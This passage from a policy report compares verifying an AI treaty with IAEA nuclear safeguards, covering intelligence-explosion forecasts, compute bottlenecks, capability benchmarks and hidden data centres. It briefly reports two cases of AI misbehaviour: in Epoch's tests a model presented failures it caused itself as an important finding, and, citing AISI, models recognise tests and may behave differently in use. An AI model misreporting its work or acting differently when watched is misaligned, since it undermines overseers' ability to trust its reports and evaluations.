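Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled this feedback for Forethought, a research nonprofit, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They start from AI that can do all AI research and estimate how much progress better software alone could bring. They assume methods could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching their limits. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of progress. Because the inputs are uncertain, they set a range for each and run the model on many random combinations.

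Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. These figures measure progress at recent rates, not the time needed to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress beyond fully automated research, the first figure suggests about a 60% chance of reaching it within a year. New chips would speed up progress further.

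James Tillman, also of Forethought, doubts one estimate of how efficient AI could ultimately become. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. A lower limit on efficiency would reduce how far an intelligence explosion could go, but it might not slow the first hundredfold gain much.

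The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, divides the step into milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between the best people and the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks |

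AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work would probably fall somewhere in the first three rows. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts most weight on "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps getting faster only if taste improves more quickly than good ideas become harder to find. In the median case, taste doesn't improve fast enough on its own, and each doubling in research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the last.

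Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The forecasting model's figures were 26% and 43%. He raised both mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. In August 2026 the project updated the forecasting model to include the time it takes to train each new AI model, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

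If the permitted level were set at automated coding, Lifland's forecast puts the chance that superintelligence would still be at least one year away at about 70%, and at least three years away at about 40%. But he was forecasting for a leading company working at full speed, and a violator with fewer chips would take longer.

### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

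The public evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

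METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

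Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If methods supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier growth, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a wider range of two to three because the size of the speedup is uncertain. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the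 easier ideas.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such reports are weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate this kind of speedup accurately. METR had previously measured how much AI helped software developers and found a speedup of only 4 to 20%. It thought the true figure was higher, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

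The November assessment changed several forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress to AI, about what METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% imply. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. On that forecast, AI might go from automating all AI research to matching top experts at nearly everything within months.

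They checked the forecast in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the speedup reported by staff gives mid-2028, although the self-reports may be too optimistic. They also reran their model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The same post reports a simple model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

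Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. But he is describing AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is closer to the third of the four milestones above than to superintelligence in the stronger sense, so his dates don't cover the whole step. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued the sceptical side in September, before METR published its assessment.

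These forecasts have changed too much to support a precise breakout time. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was mid-2032, three to five years later than the project's earlier forecast. In November 2026, he expected the superhuman researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

The project's model is also sensitive to its assumptions. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model had 33 adjustable inputs in early 2026, and changing just one could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That input describes whether longer coding tasks become harder or easier for AI to master. The project has since given most weight to other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

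### The shortage of computing power for experiments

The main argument for a slower step is that researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them, and tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

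If AI makes researchers five times as productive and they get no more chips, progress is about 2.4 times as fast (5^0.55). The hundredfold gain in the worked example then takes 21 months instead of ten. For progress to be five times as fast without more chips, AI would have to make researchers about nineteen times as productive.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive. If it did so in proportion, Tadepalli estimates, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase, because a company can run many more small experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. If AI's share is that small, progress would speed up less as AI improved, unless companies kept adding chips.

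Some ideas also require large experiments to test. Tillman and Davidson discuss methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might reject the next such method because it looked useless in their tests.

Writing code faster speeds up only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double the output. Readers made similar points in response to an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, of the reported rise in Anthropic's code output. One said that cheaper code let their company test more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before.

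Lifland expects companies with huge amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. Neither reply rules out computing power becoming a limit later, when AI does far more of the research. In Greenblatt's formula, that limit would slow progress without ever stopping it. But if every new idea needed a large experiment, extra labour would soon add almost nothing.

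### Whether uranium enrichment is really linear

The September 2026 proposal for a margin of two to three years treats enrichment as linear, unlike AI progress. The work needed to enrich uranium increases linearly with the amount of uranium, but not with its purity.

Uranium enrichment also gets much easier as it goes along. Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 39 units of separative work for each percentage point between 0.7% and 4% uranium-235, but less than 0.3 units per point between 20% and 90%.

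However, enriching uranium doesn't give a country more centrifuges or make them run faster, and the remaining work shrinks in a way that anyone can calculate in advance. Progress in AI also increases the capacity to make further progress. A violator that made its AI researchers twice as good, or found a way to run twice as many on its chips, could immediately use them to work on the next improvement.

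Letting Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% saved it some of the work of reaching weapons grade but gave it no extra centrifuges. Letting a country use human-level AI would give it a better starting point for building superintelligence and also a large staff of AI systems to do the research. The contrast is weaker if experiments are the bottleneck, because the number of chips then limits progress much as the number of centrifuges limits enrichment.

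### What would lengthen the time

A cap on the number of chips that a country or company may hold could lengthen the step considerably. For the ten-month step in the worked example to take three years, progress would have to be about 3.6 times slower. In Greenblatt's formula, progress depends on the number of chips available for experiments raised to the power of 0.45, so regulators would need to cut those chips about seventeenfold. If the AI researchers run on the same chips, the cut also reduces research labour, and a cut of about 3.6 times is enough. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas and assume that the formula still holds after such large changes.

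A cap on the size of training runs would do much less. A cluster at Aguirre's proposed speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second could in principle complete about 860 experiments of 10²² FLOP every day, each using a hundred-thousandth of the computation he would allow for a single model. A company could therefore do a lot of research without training anything close to a forbidden model, though the cap would still make it harder to find methods that work only at large scale. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours rules on research computing power, which would also limit the small experiments.

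A ban on AI research would help most against a small secret project. With a tenth of the labour and chips, a project that would otherwise take ten months would need more than eight years. If a government seized its own data centres, the ban would help only by leaving it with less advanced methods when the violation began.

Scher and colleagues expect that AI doing AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years, and their treaty would ban such research. Their plan for verifying the ban depends partly on few people having the necessary skills. If permitted AI systems had those skills, inspectors would learn much less from interviewing researchers and would have to check what the AI was working on.

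### Measurements that could narrow the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be how much AI research slows when it has fewer chips. An AI company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare the improvements they find. If teams with many AI assistants and few chips still made rapid progress, a cap on chips would provide little protection. If they stalled, a cap could lengthen the step to superintelligence even with human-level AI in use. Forethought notes that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions, and discusses the case for making it public.

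Companies could also measure whether each doubling of efficiency takes more or less time than the last, which would show whether r is above or below 1. Estimates of the speedup from AI should ideally come from repeated trials instead of surveys. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, said in December 2025 that he would prefer to extrapolate from high-quality studies of AI-assisted coding run every six months, if they existed. Such studies may be getting harder to do, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

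Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no study could measure how far it is from human-level AI. The IAEA has a standard figure for the uranium-235 needed for a first bomb, and experts who dispute it differ by kilograms. A corresponding estimate of what it takes to reach superintelligence could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

Measurements also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later, while the whole step to superintelligence takes ten months in the worked example. Anthropic told investors in the autumn of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its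 own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

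## What inspectors can measure and what they can find

The time it takes to get from a permitted level to a banned one is useful only if somebody notices a violation before that time runs out. Nuclear inspectors check that a country still has the uranium and plutonium it has declared, and look for material and plants it has kept secret. AI inspectors would have to do the same with chips, and would also need a way to tell how capable a system is.

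### How the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA checks a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Over each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator works out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements. They weigh containers, send samples to a laboratory, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists ways a country might try to fool inspectors, such as replacing real fuel with dummies, borrowing material from another site during the inspection, or recording more waste than it threw away.

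The unaccounted amount is rarely zero, because scales have small errors and some material sticks to the pipes. The agency uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large an unaccounted amount would matter. This is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb.

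| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide or similar compounds |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide or similar compounds |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country already has all the workshops it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The IAEA's standard inspection criteria assume that any country might have these abilities, so inspectors don't have to guess how far a particular government has got.

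*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Washington non-proliferation research group NPEC, quotes IAEA guidance that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. A longer time may be acceptable in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no hidden material. Traditionally, inspectors aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These goals match the conversion times only loosely, since a country with highly enriched uranium metal could finish the bomb parts in ten days, well before a monthly inspection.

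Accounting also works less well at larger plants. The centrifuges that the 2015 deal let Iran run could process about eight tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing 57 kilograms of uranium-235. If inspectors can measure that to within 0.2%, the error is only about 110 grams. But if a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely much more on cameras, seals and frequent checks, because several bombs' worth of plutonium could go missing without showing up in the annual balance.

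Purity is easier to measure. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so inspectors can hold a detector against a container and estimate the enrichment from the intensity of those rays. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, gives a more precise figure from a tiny sample. Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA fitted pipes at Natanz with monitors that continuously measured the enrichment of the gas.

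The choice of limit is still partly a convention. The significant quantity drops from 75 to 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 20% enrichment, although uranium at 19.9% is almost as useful to a bomb-maker as uranium at 20%. But once governments have agreed on a limit, American and Iranian laboratories that test the same sample should measure the same enrichment.

### Why no instrument can read "human level"

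Inspectors could measure computation fairly well. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so counting them avoids the errors of weighing powders and gases. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most computation the chips could have done. Aguirre assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to check whether the developer described it truthfully.

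However, training compute is only a stand-in for capability, and capability has no agreed unit. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A treaty that banned anything above 165 overall would ban GPT-6 Astra and permit Fable 5.1. The same limit on the software engineering score would do the reverse, because Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra scores 164.

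Negotiators could reasonably prefer either score. The overall index is closer to the usual idea of general ability, but the software engineering score may better indicate how much a model could help build its successor. Each government would also have a reason to prefer the score on which its own companies' models stayed below the limit.

The gap in results is even wider between mathematics and office work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture is a famous one about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Later that month, the company published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,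 a benchmark of very difficult math problems.

Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the marks and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. An inspector who looked only at the index would have missed this difference.

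In an earlier round of the same tests, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra used too low a limit on answer length in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

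These results also depend on which tasks Epoch chose. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. This makes sense for a group tracking what AI still can't do, but if a treaty's inspectors did the same, AI would always seem to fall short of human level, however many tasks it had mastered. The results also depend on which people AI is compared with. In the November round, two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre but not an Epoch employee's.

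Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, judges the same model more generously in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI here as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. It turned a small keyboard into a game console without instructions, and it drew up a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. But it fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, so he calls it "Jagged AGI".

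Mollick also describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famous literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. After he complained, the model produced a much better one. It took only minutes to make each correction, but Mollick had to point out the faults, and he found it hard to say whether they came from the AI or from his instructions. An inspector could face the same difficulty, because a system that fails a test might pass after a day of better prompting.

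One way around these difficulties is to limit particular dangerous abilities instead of using human level as the limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that would stop a training run once the model reached a certain score on a test of offensive hacking. Such a rule avoids the question of which people to compare the model with. But inspectors would need a test on which models could still improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so that test can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous.

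Models also often recognise when they are being tested, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, so their behaviour in a test may not show how they will behave in use.

A treaty based on capability would therefore have to specify the tasks, the people whose work sets the standard, and how long testers may spend trying to get a system's best performance. Otherwise two honest inspectors could test the same model and disagree about whether it was legal.

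### What nuclear inspectors missed

Accurate measurements don't help inspectors find material and plants they don't know about. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers, granted by the United Nations, discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of its methods used giant electromagnets. Few outsiders were looking for this method because the United States had stopped using it for bomb production soon after the Second World War.

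Intelligence agencies hadn't found most of the programme either. American war planners had two nuclear sites on their list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20.

Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors. Inspectors came about every six months, so if the war had not stopped the work, they might have learned of the diversion only after Iraq had the material for a bomb.

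IAEA inspectors already had a legal duty to consider undeclared material. The standard agreement that countries without nuclear weapons sign with the agency, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not. But in practice, inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the most significant changes to safeguards came after 1991 and altered the whole philosophy of inspection.

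In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, which a country signs in addition to its existing agreement. Under the protocol, a country has to report on its uranium mines, which inspections otherwise leave out, and on activities that don't involve nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often within 24 hours, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to look for traces of uranium or plutonium.

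Many countries still don't accept these powers. Of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. It hadn't yet gathered enough evidence to rule out undeclared material in these countries, though this doesn't mean it suspected them of hiding any.

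In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that the government was building a secret plant at Natanz. When inspectors visited in February 2003, they found a small pilot plant and a much larger one under construction. Iran argued that it hadn't yet had to declare Natanz, because its agreement at the time required it to do so only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But it had already tested centrifuges elsewhere with undeclared uranium. Cloth samples from Natanz also contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which gave inspectors a reason to investigate but couldn't alone establish where the uranium had come from. Iran said the particles came from second-hand equipment bought abroad, and the IAEA later found that this explained most of them.

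The second secret plant was Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching it. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only a few days earlier, apparently because it knew others had found out. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, and in 2007 it had withdrawn its promise to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

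Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they could provide 2,700 SWU a year, far less than the roughly 100,000 needed to fuel a large nuclear power station. But with enough uranium already enriched to 3.67%, they could have produced material for a bomb in less than nine months. The plant's size was therefore evidence of its purpose, as Western leaders pointed out when they announced its existence.

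In both cases the first public warning came from outside the IAEA. Baker explains that the agency relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites. It combines these tips with its own information and asks to visit suspicious sites.

Under the 2015 deal, inspectors used cameras to monitor the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the most demanding parts of a centrifuge, and tracked uranium from the mines to the conversion plant. To supply a third secret plant, Iran would have needed a hidden source of uranium, a hidden plant to turn it into gas and a hidden centrifuge workshop. This gave other governments several chances to notice, at least until Iran cut off much of the inspectors' access. Inspectors could also demand to see an undeclared site, and a dispute over access could last no more than 24 days. Iran probably couldn't have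 removed every trace of uranium in that time, though it might have hidden evidence of work that didn't involve nuclear material, such as computer modelling.

Baker reviewed how well nuclear verification had worked. The strongest system in wide use, a comprehensive agreement combined with an Additional Protocol, had no known major failures, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed secret sites. This is encouraging, but the record wouldn't include a violation that nobody has found, and Baker found only a few serious attempts at cheating across all the strongest systems he studied.

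### How small a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI treaty into three tasks. Inspectors must check that known data centres follow the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that nobody already has a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden data centres is the first of these tasks to become impossible.

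They think the other two tasks are easier with today's technology. If inspectors couldn't tell what a known data centre was doing, they could cut off its power. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow every new chip to its destination, and governments could stop production as a last resort. If this worked, inspectors would need to find only the chips hidden before the treaty began.

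Using satellite images, building permits and company documents, Epoch has identified data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch has linked 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

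Satellites are good at detecting large data centres because their cooling equipment is visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer tested on satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

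The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would take to reach the lowest and highest training caps proposed so far. It assumes every chip runs at full speed. Real training runs usually reach less than half that speed, so the real times would usually be at least twice as long.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
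|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

The sites that satellites are likely to miss would be too slow to matter under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but under a cap of 10²⁴, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could complete a banned training run in a few weeks. Scher and colleagues' treaty has the lower cap, so it has to rely mainly on controlling the supply of chips and on informants.

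These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put a data centre underground or inside an existing factory. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could entirely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Such a site could exceed even the highest cap within a year. They stress that the range is very uncertain, that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

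Nobody has defined a significant quantity of chips, but one rough measure is the number of H100s that could reach the cap in one year at full speed. That is about 32,000 for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and 32 for a cap of 10²⁴. A million missing chips would be around 30 significant quantities under the high cap and 30,000 under the low one. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of even one significant quantity. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary companies and are spread across many places, but a treaty with the low cap would still begin with accounts far less complete than the IAEA would accept for uranium.

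Smuggling can make a useful number of chips disappear. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At about $40,000 each, that would be roughly 75,000 chips, more than two significant quantities under the high cap.

The concentration of chips in two countries makes inspectors' task somewhat easier. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If both joined an agreement, inspectors could reach more than four-fifths of that computing power through two governments.

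Nuclear inspectors have already had to adapt to smaller plants. Early gaseous diffusion plants for enriching uranium covered huge areas and used enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuge plants are so much smaller that governments came to rely more on tracking what goes into them, as they did in Iran. Tracking chips from the factory would follow the same approach, but would protect less against chips stockpiled before tracking began. A secret enrichment plant needs about six tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb, so its operators risk detection each time they get more, whereas a hidden data centre that already has its chips needs only electricity and perhaps spare parts.

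### What more access would solve

How much inspectors can find depends partly on what governments let them do. They can use satellites without a government's permission. Aircraft and drones could show more detail and view buildings from the side, but they need access to the country's airspace. They would help inspectors identify a suspicious chiller, though Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they still show only the outside of a building.

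Electricity records would help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to check. They would also have to check other users with steady demand, such as smelters and the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to find among millions of ordinary customers. A government could also keep a data centre out of the records by building its own generator.

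If inspectors could enter buildings on demand, they could settle most doubts about a site they already suspected, but they would still need to know which building to enter. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling fans have the same limitation because they have to be near the site. Finding small sites would depend mostly on informants, sales records and spies, as finding Natanz and Fordow did. A small data centre also has fewer employees who could report it.

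Access would make the greatest difference at known data centres, where inspectors could count the chips, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work. Baker thinks governments could accept this because almost all of them disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections, provided the rules covered only large-scale training. But engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing commercial secrets. The former adviser on chip export controls doubts this is possible.

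Baker also recommends starting to build an inspection system before the political will for a full treaty exists. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, American and Soviet inspectors checked medium-range missiles before they checked the long-range missiles that mattered more. A modest register of data centres could give governments the legal powers and experience to expand the system quickly after a scare. Iraq nearly built a bomb before governments agreed to strengthen nuclear inspections. If a country got that close to superintelligence, there might not be time for reform.

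Access to the models would give inspectors better evidence of capability. They could test systems before release, without the safeguards that companies add for customers, and see how the companies' own researchers use them. METR's staff could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research only because they spent weeks inside the company. But even with complete access, inspectors wouldn't know which tasks count towards human level or how close a model is to superintelligence.

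Inspectors would also struggle to find copies of a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could check every copy in a declared data centre without knowing whether somebody had taken another one home. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a stolen copy of a permitted human-level system could run in a building that satellites would not pick out.

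## Whether a fixed limit keeps its meaning as technology improves

A fixed limit can lose its meaning as technology improves. The boundary between low and highly enriched uranium has been 20% for decades, but scientists now dispute whether that is low enough. Better centrifuges have also shortened the time a country needs to get from a permitted enrichment level to a bomb. A compute cap would lose its meaning faster, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

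### Where the 20% boundary came from

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with other countries for peaceful use, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The following August, his National Security Council approved exports of fuel for research reactors as long as it was "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially defined that phrase. Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition in a memorandum that Brown and Glaser later studied in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*.

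Using information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Hafstad considered uranium enriched up to 10% safe in any quantity. He would also allow exports of uranium between 10% and 20%, but only with a second limit, on quantity, that kept the total held by any one country too small for a bomb. The 20% boundary was a compromise between security and performance, because a lower figure would have made the reactors worse. American research reactors used fuel at about 93%, and a foreign reactor with 20% fuel would need only 20 to 25% more uranium-235 to do the same job.

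The quantity limit didn't last. Hafstad had expected customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and one of these could use up most of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States abandoned the purity limit too and began exporting weapons-grade fuel, almost 18 tonnes by 1978. Officials then grew worried about proliferation and started a programme to replace this fuel with uranium enriched to less than 20%. They did not bring back the quantity limit, which Brown and Glaser say had been forgotten.

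There was also a technical reason to choose a figure just below 20% for research reactors. Less enriched fuel produces more plutonium, so lowering the enrichment too far would reduce the risk from uranium but increase the risk from plutonium. *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) examines this tradeoff.

### The dispute over fuel just below the line

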